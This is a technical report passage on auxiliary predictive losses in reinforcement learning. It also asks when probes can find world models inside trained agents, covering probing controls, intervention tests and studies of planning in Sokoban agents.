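In the usual design, an encoder f turns the state s into a list of features, f(s), also known as the latent state. A value or policy head reads these features and determines the action. A prediction head, g, reads the same features together with an action and predicts something about the next step. If the target is the next latent state, training minimises

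loss = L_RL + λ ‖ g(f(s), a) − f(s') ‖²

where L_RL is the agent's ordinary reinforcement learning loss, the double bars measure the distance between two lists of features, and λ sets the weight of the *auxiliary predictive loss*. With λ = 0, this is ordinary model-free learning. With a larger λ, prediction errors also change the encoder. After training, the agent no longer needs the prediction head, so the predictions affect its behaviour only through their past effect on the encoder.

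*Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces auxiliary tasks back to 1990, when researchers presented them as hints that help a network learn faster. UNREAL, a deep reinforcement learning agent from 2016, combined reward prediction with a task based on the pixels on its screen. DeepMDP (2019) trained its encoder to support predictions of the reward and the next latent state, with theoretical guarantees for the resulting model. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) introduced SPR, which adds latent prediction to Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning. SPR predicts several steps ahead and compares the directions of the predicted and actual latent states. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other prediction targets, including the end of the episode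 and values over several time horizons.

### Why doesn't the encoder output a constant?

In latent prediction, the network produces both the prediction and its target, so an encoder that gives every state the same features makes the next latent state perfectly predictable, but the features are useless. Predicting pixels doesn't have this problem, because the environment determines the pixels. The ordinary reinforcement learning loss discourages a constant encoder, but only weakly if rewards are rare.

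Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study latent prediction on its own, using a table of features Φ and a matrix F that predicts the next features from the present ones. They prove that two measures together prevent collapse:

- *A stopped gradient.* Training treats the target f(s') as fixed and changes the encoder only through the prediction.
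- *A fast predictor.* The prediction head always reaches its best fit before the encoder changes.

The first measure matters because the loss is a squared distance, so halving every feature cuts the loss to a quarter. If training could also move the target, it could easily reduce the loss by shrinking the features.

The second measure relies on the errors of a least-squares fit being orthogonal to every feature. The encoder's updates are combinations of these errors, so they are orthogonal to the features too. This means Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant and the features rotate without changing their lengths or the angles between them.

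In the three-cell corridor, for example, a single feature that detects cell 1 has values (1, 0, 0). Its expected values after one step are (2/3, 1/3, 0). The best prediction multiplies the present feature by 2/3, which gives (2/3, 0, 0) and leaves an error of 1/3 in cell 2. The first update therefore raises the feature in cell 2. As training continues, the feature keeps its length of 1 but spreads along the corridor until it is about 0.58 in every cell.

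This final feature is constant, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The guarantee stops features from vanishing or merging with each other, but a lone feature can still become constant and therefore useless. When there are two features at right angles, at most one can become constant.

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random environments with two features each. The features began to align when the researchers let the gradient flow into the target or added noise to the predictor. With ordinary training steps instead of continuous ones, the features partly collapsed even when the researchers blocked that gradient and added no noise.

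Many agents compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, as SPR does. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to this case and to heads that receive the action, still assuming linear networks. They also trained nonlinear networks to control simulated robots. When the gradient could flow into the target, the encoders lost many of their 50 independent directions, and returns fell. Stopping the gradient reduced both problems.

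### Which features does self-prediction favour?

Suppose that training covers all states equally, that the features start at right angles with length 1, and that P_π, the transition matrix averaged over the policy's actions, is symmetric. Tang and colleagues prove that the quantity

Tr( FᵀF ), where F = ΦᵀP_πΦ

never falls during training. For a set of eigenvectors, it is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. In the corridor, the constant and position features score 1 + 4/9 ≈ 1.44, the highest possible score for two features. Value learning with many random rewards favours similar features, but self-prediction doesn't need any reward.

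But training may never reach the highest score. In one two-state environment, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8, and a single feature that starts near the second eigenvector never reaches the first. If P_π isn't symmetric, the score can even fall. The score usually rose substantially in random environments, but Tang and colleagues built a three-state environment where it barely changed. Adding a second set of features that predicts backwards in time fixes the problem in that environment. In a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks, adding backward prediction helped on some tasks and hurt on others, with little overall effect.

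The results above concern dynamics averaged over actions. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version with a separate prediction matrix for each action, which is closer to what practical agents use. The analysis assumes that the agent chooses all actions equally often and that the actions' transition matrices are symmetric and share the same eigenvectors. Under these assumptions, the averaged loss favours eigenvectors for which the square of the average eigenvalue is large, while the action-conditional loss favours those for which the average of the squared eigenvalues is large. The second quantity exceeds the first by the variance of the eigenvalue across actions, so the action-conditional loss gives extra weight to features that distinguish actions.

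Suppose an agent sits in a room with a lamp and a window. At each step it either flips the lamp's switch or waits, with equal probability. The weather outside is either sunny or rainy, and at each step it stays the same with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does. The lamp feature is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and the weather feature is 1 when it is sunny and −1 when it is rainy.

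| Feature | Eigenvalue if the agent flips the switch | Eigenvalue if it waits | Square of the average | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weather | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Lamp | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp × weather | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

With room for two features, the averaged loss favours the constant and the weather. It leaves out the lamp, which can't be predicted without knowing the agent's action. The action-conditional loss favours the constant and the lamp.

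Under the same assumptions, Khetarpal and colleagues prove that maximising the action-conditional score is equivalent to finding the features that best approximate every action's transition matrix. This is the most direct link between an auxiliary loss and a world model, but the approximation may be poor if there are few features. In the example, the two favoured features and their prediction matrices predict the lamp's next state exactly, but they give sun and rain a probability of 0.5 each, when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The largest error is 0.4, compared with 0.45 for the averaged version. With all four features, the error would be zero.

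In deep reinforcement learning tests, the action-conditional loss did better than the averaged one on three of four gridworld tasks and two of three simple control tasks, and about equally well on the remaining two tasks. In random 10-state environments, it mainly helped represent the differences between actions. The mean squared error for Q-values was only slightly lower than with the averaged loss (8.01 against 8.31), but the error for how much better each action was than the policy's average fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

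### Enough for values, rewards or observations

Ni and colleagues compare auxiliary losses by the information they require the encoder to keep. They distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the features must determine |
|---|---|
| Value | The optimal Q-values |
| Self-predictive | The expected reward and the probabilities of the next latent state, for each action |
| Observation-predictive | The expected reward and the probabilities of the next observation, for each action |

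An encoder that satisfies one level also satisfies the levels above it in the table, but not necessarily those below. With γ = 0.9, for example, a state whose only reward is 1 now has the same value as a state whose only reward is about 1.11 one step later. An encoder that only has to support values can therefore give both states the same features, but a self-predictive encoder can't, because their next rewards differ.

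Self-prediction can still miss much of the dynamics. In the four-state environment, suppose the encoder gives L and R the same features, M. Both actions in S then lead to M, and both actions in M lead to G. These features are enough to predict every reward, Q-value and next latent state perfectly, but not whether action a in S leads to L or R. Swapping which action leads to L and which leads to R would not change the loss. An observation-predictive encoder would have to distinguish L from R if they looked different.

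Ni and colleagues also prove that an encoder needs no separate reward loss if it supports the optimal Q-values and predictions of the next latent state. The Bellman equation gives the expected reward as

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max Q(z', a') ]

where z is the present latent state, z' is the next one, and the maximum is over the next action a'. For action a in S, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, the correct reward.

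In a random environment, the squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the average next latent state, plus the variance of the next latent state, which no prediction can reduce. If the gradient flows into the target, training can lower this variance by giving possible successors similar features, even if the agent needs to tell them apart. Ni and colleagues show that stopping the gradient removes this bias, so the prediction can reach the correct average. As with Q-values, though, different transition probabilities can produce the same average.

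*Value-consistency losses* require the network to capture even less of the dynamics. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-values calculated from SPR's predicted latent states were consistently wrong. Their method calculates Q-values from both the predicted latent state and the real one, and trains the network to make them match. For the action the agent took, the target includes the rewards it then received. They also keep SPR's loss because it helps stabilise learning early in training, when the Q-values are still inaccurate.

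This applies value equivalence to training an encoder, so predicting L instead of R does not increase the loss, even if the encoder distinguishes them.

### Irrelevant inputs

Predicting latent states instead of full observations can help when much of the input is irrelevant. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. As they added more, agents trained to predict observations got worse much faster than agents trained to predict latent states.

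The theory of self-prediction offers an explanation. Fresh random noise has an eigenvalue of 0 because its present value doesn't help predict the next one, so self-prediction doesn't train the encoder to keep it. The test is therefore an easy case for self-prediction. Predictable distractions are harder to filter. If the agent in the room earns reward only for having the lamp on, the weather is irrelevant, but the averaged loss still favours encoding the weather over the lamp.

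Agents with no predictive loss had no reason to represent the noise, but they did even worse than agents that predicted observations. Ni and colleagues found this surprising.

The results differed on 20 gridworld tasks with clean observations, where the agents saw only part of the environment and earned a reward only on success. Predicting observations worked best on average, followed by predicting latent states and then learning only from values. Ni and colleagues suggest predicting latent states in noisy environments and predicting observations when rewards are sparse.

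### Agents that learn a model but don't plan

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent that relies heavily on predictive losses, to test whether the main benefit of learning a model is the features it produces. One encoder turns the state into features, and a second combines those features with an action. A linear head uses the combined features to predict the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode will end. Training feeds the predicted features back in to predict several steps ahead.

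MR.Q trains both encoders only on these predictions. The value network takes the combined features as input, while the policy takes the state features. The agent acts by running its policy. It doesn't search through the learned model or train on imagined trajectories.

The design builds on the older equivalence between linear value learning and linear models. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for linear values that TD learning converges to,

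| Q − Q_π | ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · max( e_r + w_max · e_d )

where Q_π is the true Q-value, e_r is the error in the predicted reward, e_d is the total error in the predicted next features, and w_max is the largest weight in the value function. The maximum is over all states and actions. So an accurate model guarantees accurate values, but not the reverse. The bound can also be loose. With γ = 0.99, w_max = 1 and errors of 0.01 in each prediction, it allows an error of 2 in a Q-value.

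Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with the same settings in 118 environments. It scored highest in both versions of DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robotics tasks, and slightly below a specialised agent in Gym locomotion. Dreamer scored higher on Atari but used 40 times as many parameters.

They then changed parts of the design and measured the average change in score:

| Change | Gym locomotion | DeepMind Control (physical measurements) | DeepMind Control (images) | Atari |
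|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoders on values instead of predictions | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Predict only one step ahead | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| Use a nonlinear prediction head | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Follow the linear theory more closely | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |

The scale differs by benchmark, with a score of 1 matching the model-free agent TD3 in Gym, the maximum reward in DeepMind Control, and human performance on Atari.

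The first row shows that predictive losses can matter a great deal, although the effect is small when the robots learn from images. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from predicting the dynamics, because the change also removes the predictions of rewards and episode endings. The last row is a reason not to rely too much on the theory. That variant restores a linear value function and a policy-dependent prediction target, and lets the encoder change its own target. Together these changes do more harm than removing the predictive losses altogether.

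REPPO, the agent in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), also predicts its own latent states. This auxiliary loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that the loss helps the network retain information when the reward provides little guidance.

Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, report strong results in 80 environments with ULD, an agent that also doesn't plan. Its losses and theorems closely follow MR.Q's, so it adds little independent support for the approach. Acharjee and Ravindran also report no ablations that separate the effect of the predictive losses from that of the rest of the design.

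### Dynamics by design

Auxiliary losses give us a direct reason to look for dynamics inside an agent, but the dynamics may be in the prediction head instead of the encoder. Tang and colleagues note that if every state has its own feature, the best prediction matrix is P_π, the policy's transition matrix. The head then contains all the transition probabilities and the encoder contains only a label for each state, so discarding the head removes the model.

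A small encoder or a simple head makes this less likely. In MR.Q, the head is linear, so if its predictions are accurate, a linear map can recover the next state's features from the combined features of the current state and action. But the policy takes only the state features as input, and these must support the predictions but need not contain the outcome of each action.

A world model learned through an auxiliary predictive loss isn't implicit, because designers built a component to learn it, regardless of where in the network the dynamics end up. MR.Q chooses actions in a model-free way, but it learns an explicit transition function for its latent states. Finding dynamics in its encoders would therefore not show that an agent trained only to earn reward would learn them too.

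A fairer test would examine the version of MR.Q whose encoders learn only from values. That version scores lower, which suggests that value learning produces less useful features in the same amount of training. But those features might still encode the dynamics, since the predictive losses might help mainly by making the agent learn faster.

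## When do these arguments predict that a probe will find dynamics?

Probes are trained on a network's activations, but most of the theorems are about its outputs, and the work on value learning and auxiliary losses mostly describes tendencies. We can still work out what each argument implies for a probe, and in one case the implication is exact.

### Many answers, one activation

The recovery methods combine many of an agent's answers. A probe usually has much less information, because it reads only the network's activations for one input.

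Richens and colleagues infer that because the policy contains a world model, the activations do too. This inference is therefore sound only for the activations for all inputs taken together. Let h(s, g) be the activations in state s under goal g. If the first actions for all goals determine the dynamics, then so do the activations h(s, g) for all goals, but the activations for one goal might not.

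Suppose the agent has to choose between making a transition happen at most k times in ten tries and making it happen more than k times. At k = 5, "more than k" is the better choice whether the transition has a probability of 0.7 or 0.9, so the activations in the last hidden layer can be the same in both cases. At k = 7, the best choices differ, so the activations must differ too, but only enough to separate the two choices. A network might instead calculate the probability and compare it with k, which the theorem allows but doesn't require. In that case, a probe could find the probability for any k.

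Even if one activation contains the dynamics, they may be hard to read, because identifiability doesn't limit how complicated the calculation needed to recover them can be. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give one reason to expect simpler encodings. They prove that networks trained on many tasks recover the hidden variables that generated their data, provided that the networks favour low-degree functions (roughly, those that combine only a few variables at a time). The result depends on the network's architecture, and the hidden variables need not include transition probabilities.

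### When a linear probe must exist

The most favourable case is a critic (a network that predicts values) with a separate output for each combination of action and goal. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published theorem, but it needs only the linear system of Letcher and colleagues.

Let φ(s) be the list of activations in the last hidden layer, including one that is always 1. The outputs are linear, so the Q-values for action a, one per goal, are

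Q(s, a) = W_a φ(s)

where W_a contains the output weights for action a. The Bellman equation gives a second expression for the same Q-values:

Q(s, a) = M P(· | s, a)

Here P(· | s, a) is the list of next-state probabilities, and M records what entering each state is worth under each goal. If M has full column rank, which takes at least as many goals as states, then M⁺M is the identity matrix. Setting the two expressions equal and multiplying by M⁺ gives

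P(· | s, a) = M⁺ W_a φ(s)

The matrix M⁺W_a doesn't depend on the state, so it is a linear probe for the effects of action a. The probe is exact if the Q-values are exact. If the Q-values for some state and action are off by a total of η over all goals, the total error in the probabilities is at most ‖M⁺‖₁ η.

A trained probe can do better than this formula. In the random four-state environment, let q_G, q_L and q_R be an action's Q-values for reaching G, L and R. Solving the equations, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives the probability of entering S as about

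27 (1 − q_G − 0.1 q_L − 0.1 q_R)

The factor of 27 made a small error in q_G so damaging in the earlier extraction. A probe trained on real transitions can avoid this problem because no action in this environment leads to S. It can learn to ignore q_G and use q_L as the probability of L, q_R as the probability of R, and 1 − q_L − q_R as the probability of G. Some of its accuracy then comes from its training data, in which S never comes next.

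We also learn little about the hidden layer when a probe succeeds in this case. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* only if no equally simple map can recover it from the network's output. Here M⁺ can recover the dynamics directly from the Q-values, so the task itself requires the last hidden layer to contain them.

### What breaks the derivation

Many critics take the goal as an input and return Q-values for that goal alone, so their activations have to support only one of the equations at a time. In the deterministic four-state environment, both actions in S have a Q-value of 0.9 when the goal is to reach G, so the activations don't need to encode where either action leads. When the goal is to reach L, the Q-values are 1 and 0, so the activations must at least distinguish the two actions.

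We can restore the derivation by running the network on the same state under every goal and concatenating the activations. All the Q-values are linear functions of this combined vector, so a linear probe must exist under the same conditions as before. We could then compare this probe with one that reads the activations for a single goal. If the second did just as well on transitions held out from both, the network would be encoding more about the dynamics than it needs to produce its current output.

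The derivation also holds if the critic computes each Q-value as the dot product of state-action features and goal features, because the goal features then act as output weights. Some agents trained by contrastive learning pursue a single goal, but Letcher and colleagues describe their critic as learning that one policy's Q-values for every goal state. For such a critic, M always has full rank, though whether a linear probe must exist still depends on how the critic combines its inputs.

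With fewer goals than states, M can't have full column rank, so different probabilities can give the same Q-values. A linear probe may still exist, but the derivation no longer guarantees one. Deterministic environments are a partial exception. If all the columns of M are different, the next state is the one whose column, M(s'), matches Q(s, a). We can find it by choosing the state with the highest score

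2 M(s') · Q(s, a) − ‖M(s')‖²

This score is the negative squared distance between the two lists, apart from a term that is the same for every s'. The score is linear in the Q-values and therefore in φ(s), so a linear classifier can identify the next state even if the critic has only one goal.

The classifier may be very fragile, though. In the four-state environment with a bonus of 0.05 for entering R, Q(S, a) is 0.9 and L correctly scores highest, but it beats S by only 0.002. A probe would need very precise Q-values and large weights to exploit such a small difference, so we could not conclude much if it failed.

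A layer can also be too narrow. Suppose an action leads from 60 different cells to 60 different destinations. The 60 lists of next-state probabilities are linearly independent, so no linear map from a layer with 20 features can reproduce them all. If M has full column rank, the Q-values for that action also need at least 60 features, so a narrower critic must get some of them wrong. Its errors are smallest if it ignores the differences in probability that barely affect the Q-values, which are the ones M⁺ has to magnify. A linear classifier needs fewer features because it only has to give the right destination the highest score.

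Finally, many networks output only preferences between actions. Suppose a policy network's score for each action is its Q-value plus some unknown amount that depends on the state and goal. The unknown amount cancels when we subtract one action's scores from another's, which leaves

P(· | s, a) − P(· | s, b) = M⁺ (W_a − W_b) φ(s)

A linear probe could then find the difference between the two actions' effects. But in L, both actions lead to G, so the difference is zero and can't be used to determine where they lead. A policy trained directly on reward might not encode even this difference, because an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action only needs to rank the best action first.

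### Predictions for different agents

The table applies these points to the agents covered by the theorems and to agents with an auxiliary predictive loss. "One activation" means the activations a network produces for one input.

| Agent | What its outputs determine | Should one activation carry it? | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with one sparse reward | How far each next state is from the reward, but not which of several equally distant states it is | Only the distance | A probe distinguishes equally distant next states on new transitions |
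| Critic with one dense reward in a deterministic world | Every next state, if the values of entering them all differ and the Q-values are precise | Yes, for a linear classifier, but perhaps too faintly to detect | The classifier fails even though the Q-values are accurate and the values of entering different states are far apart |
| Multi-goal critic with one output per goal | All transition probabilities, given enough independent goals | Yes, linearly | A linear probe fails even though the Q-values are accurate and M⁺ magnifies errors only slightly |
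| Multi-goal critic with the goal as an input | The same, across all goals | Not necessarily, but the joined activations for all goals should | A probe fails on the joined activations, or does equally well on those for one goal |
| Single-task policy | The best action in each state | Only the action | A probe finds next-state probabilities that the choice of action doesn't reveal |
| Policy for sequential goals | All transition probabilities within a margin of error, across many goals | Only which alternative is more likely to succeed | A probe correctly ranks the probabilities of transitions that call for the same choice |
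| Policy robust to shifts | The causal model upstream of the utility, across many shifts | Only the choice for the present shift | A probe finds the causal links from activations under a single shift |
| Agent with an auxiliary predictive loss | The prediction target, such as the next latent state | Yes, in the features that feed a simple prediction head | A probe can't find the target even though the predictive loss is low |

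The predictions differ in how much a probe result would test them. For the multi-goal critic with one output per goal, accurate Q-values mathematically guarantee that the probe exists. If a researcher couldn't find it, the likely explanation would be that the probe was poorly trained or the Q-values were inaccurate.

Where the table lists only a distance or a choice as the content of an activation, that is the minimum good performance requires, and a network can always encode more. Finding detailed dynamics in a single-task policy would not contradict any theorem, but it would mean that they came from something other than the task's requirements. One candidate is bootstrapping, which makes the features of successive states more similar.

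For the policy with sequential goals, we could fix k at 5 and look only at transitions with probabilities of 0.7 or more, which all require the same choice. If a probe could still distinguish 0.7 from 0.9 for transitions it wasn't trained on, the activations would contain a more precise estimate than the choice requires.

### How a probe can learn the dynamics itself

In a fully observed environment, the current state and action determine the next-state probabilities. The network receives the state as its input, so a probe that can recover the state from the activations can also learn where each action leads. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input.

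In a small environment, even a linear probe can fit a false transition function as perfectly as the true one. Suppose a layer has 512 units and the environment has 68 cells. The activations for the 68 cells can easily be linearly independent, and a linear probe can then match them to any 68 answers we choose. A layer can be too narrow for the linear derivation to apply, but it can also be so wide that a linear probe's success is not evidence that the layer encodes the dynamics.

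Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should measure how much information a representation contains about a property, and that the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They reject the usual choice between saying that the representation encodes the property and saying that the probe learned it. Processing an input can't add information about the property, so a language model's representations can't contain more information about grammar than the original sentence.

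For dynamics, Pimentel and colleagues' argument means that a picture of the current state contains all the information about the next state, and so do the activations of an untrained network if they differ for every state. This is correct, but it makes it trivial to ask whether a trained agent contains the dynamics. They conclude that researchers need a better definition of how easy information is to extract. A useful probing experiment has to show that training made the dynamics easier to extract.

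### Four controls

The first control, which Li and colleagues require, trains the same kind of probe on the raw input. How informative this is depends on the form of the input. If the input has one entry per cell, set to 1 for the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, a linear probe on it can store every transition and score perfectly, so no hidden layer can beat it. If the input gives coordinates, a linear probe can learn that "right" adds 1 to the horizontal position, but it will make mistakes at walls, and those mistakes show which transitions are worth testing.

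An untrained network with the same architecture is a second control. Hidden layers often have many more dimensions than the input, which can make a linear probe more powerful regardless of what the network has learned. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using a random function from inputs to activations as a control. If a probe works as well on random activations as on trained ones, its success isn't evidence of anything the network learned in training.

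Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* test how much a probe can memorise. In their main example, a probe has to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's *selectivity*:

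| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise most of the random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in an accessible form. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also presents selectivity as a way to check whether high accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's capacity.

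To apply this to dynamics, we could assign each state-action pair a random next state and train the probe to predict it. On a grid, the random next state should be a neighbouring cell. Otherwise the probe could do better on the real task merely because real moves are short.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found a related effect in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word was easier to read from the first layer. In an agent, a layer that clearly identifies the current state could similarly help a probe to memorise transitions.

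The fourth control is to train the probe on some combinations of state and action and test it on others. A probe that has only memorised transitions will fail this test. But if the environment follows simple rules, the probe can learn them from the training transitions and apply them to the held-out ones. On an empty grid, it would need only a few examples to learn what "right" does.

Held-out transitions are therefore most informative when the dynamics are irregular. If a designer draws each action's destination at random, the other transitions don't help predict it, so a probe that predicts it must get the information from the activations. The probe's training data must still include that destination, reached from another state or by another action. In the four-state environment, a probe trained without any transitions to L could not learn which activations correspond to L.

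### When the agent can't see everything

Pimentel and colleagues define the *gain* of a representation as the information it provides about a property beyond what a chosen control provides. If the control is the current state and action, the gain for the next state is always zero in a fully observed environment. If the agent sees only part of the state, its memory can provide information about the next state that its current observation lacks, so the gain can be positive.

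A positive gain shows that the agent has retained useful information from the past, but that information might describe only the present state. If an agent remembers which room it is in, a probe can use that memory to help predict the next observation, even if the agent doesn't represent the effect of any action.

The raw-input control also has to include past observations. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by Floris Takens about deterministic systems that change smoothly. If the state has n dimensions, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive observations, each a single number, contains a distorted but complete copy of the state. So even if a probe finds the full state in an agent's memory, an equally simple probe might be able to read it from the last few observations.

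A stronger test varies the dynamics between episodes, as Yamin and colleagues did in their corridor with swapped actions. A probe on the current observation then can't beat chance at identifying which version the agent faces, so if a probe on the agent's memory succeeds, the memory must contain something the agent has learned about its actions. Dynamics that never change could still be absent from the memory.

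The theorems are less useful for predicting when a probe will find dynamics. In Cifuentes's extension to partly observed environments, a policy can determine the dynamics even if the agent can't recognise its current state. A probe of the agent's activations might therefore find neither that state nor the dynamics.

### Does the model belong to the agent or the extractor?

If recovering a world model takes an elaborate procedure, one could object that the model exists only in the procedure's output. The clearest example is the tic-tac-toe lookup table of Li and colleagues. The many-goal recovery algorithm would also find transition probabilities in a mere table of first actions.

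Richens and colleagues reply that their algorithm is unsupervised. It has no access to the true dynamics, and the same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. Given policies from two environments, it returns two different models, and the difference can only come from the policies. A probe, by contrast, is trained on correct answers, and they point out that this makes it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together.

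This reply shows where the information comes from, but not that the agent has assembled it into anything like a model, since the algorithm also works on the table. P-learning is an intermediate case. It doesn't train on real transitions either, but it receives the reward functions, and in continuous environments it starts from the assumption that states change little in one step.

Another reason to doubt that a capable agent is just a table is how large the table would have to be. In the 20-state environment of Richens and colleagues, a table for 50 tries per transition would need about 100,000 first actions, whereas the dynamics contain at most 500 probabilities above zero. A network too small to store the table must use some regularity in it, and the transition probabilities are an obvious one. Success on new goals is stronger evidence against a table, because a table has no entries for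 them. But a network could also succeed with a collection of rules of thumb. Li and colleagues note that a network trained on the board game Othello seems to combine a world model with brittle heuristics.

The objection is strongest against powerful probes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a method for matching a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. In one experiment, their maps perfectly matched the algorithm to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

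Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, which they may not. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map, which might miss the algorithm, and a complex one, which might find one that the network doesn't implement. They found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. So we could measure how complex a probe has to be to find the dynamics, rather than whether any probe can, and compare that with the complexity needed for an untrained network.

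### Are tests by intervention circular?

A probe can succeed even if the agent doesn't use the information the probe decodes. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and observe the agent's behaviour. In the four-state environment, suppose the agent's goal is to reach L and a probe decodes that action a leads there. If we edit the activations until the probe decodes that a leads to R and b leads to L, an agent that uses this information should switch to b.

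Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The tests require the agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when researchers intervene on its model, which Richens and colleagues regard as equivalent to assuming low regret under interventions. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent with low regret under enough interventions already has a causal model.

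The warning applies to an argument that assumes consistent behaviour, whereas an experiment can measure it. If the agent in the example kept choosing a after the edit, that would count against the claim that it uses the information, so the test doesn't presuppose its result. Editing an activation also falls outside the theorem, which covers only changes to the environment.

Circularity is a more serious risk when researchers search for the edit that produces the behaviour they predicted. Sutter and colleagues got their perfect match this way. Their test transfers part of the network's activations from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm. They trained the maps to pass this test, and the maps passed even on random networks. Researchers can reduce the risk by limiting the probe's complexity, fixing the probe before they see how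 the agent responds to edits, and testing it on states and goals they didn't use to train it.

Passing the test still wouldn't show that the agent plans. Suppose the critic with one output per goal has as many goals as states, so that M is square. If we edit φ(s) until the linear probe outputs new probabilities P', the Q-values become exactly M P'. The action with the highest Q-value is then the one that would be best under the altered next-state probabilities, even though the critic only multiplies its features by fixed weights.

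## What has been found inside trained agents?

Researchers have looked most closely at agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. These agents don't fit any of the theorems exactly. They have a single task, but they face many levels with different walls, boxes and targets. The many-goal theorem, including the version Cifuentes proves, also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which isn't true in Sokoban because some pushes can't be undone.

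### Decoding future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network introduced by Guez and colleagues in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board, and the network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. The agent learned a policy and a value function from reward alone over 250 million steps, and was never trained to predict the next state. After training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

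Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- the side from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

In both cases the answer can also be "never". The researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode, because the answer depends on what the agent goes on to do. Each probe read only the 32 activations for its own square. Averaging the reported F1 scores for the five possible answers (1 is perfect) gives:

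| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw contents of the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The comparison with the raw input is weaker evidence than it looks, because the input at one square doesn't show where the walls and other boxes are, whereas the network's activations at that square already include information from the rest of the board. When the probes used a 3×3 patch instead, the scores for the raw input doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, while those for the network rose much less, to about 0.89 and 0.94.

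Earlier versions of the same network provide another control. Bush and colleagues retrained the probes after every million steps of the agent's training. The probes' scores rose early, and after 50 million steps they were only somewhat below their final level. So training made the future moves easier to decode, although the moves themselves also changed as the agent improved.

The probes decode a plan rather than a transition function, because they recover only what will happen if the agent follows its own policy. This is more than a single-task policy needs to pick its next move, but a recurrent agent can benefit from storing the extra information because it can reuse at the next step what it has already computed.

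The network seems to represent where the agent and boxes will go much more clearly than when they will go there. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict which action the agent would take in 1, 2 and up to 10 steps. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones, but they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board.

### Watching and editing the plan

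To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better. In the examples they show, paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. During training, time to wait began to help the agent solve extra levels at about the same stage that its plans became easy to decode.

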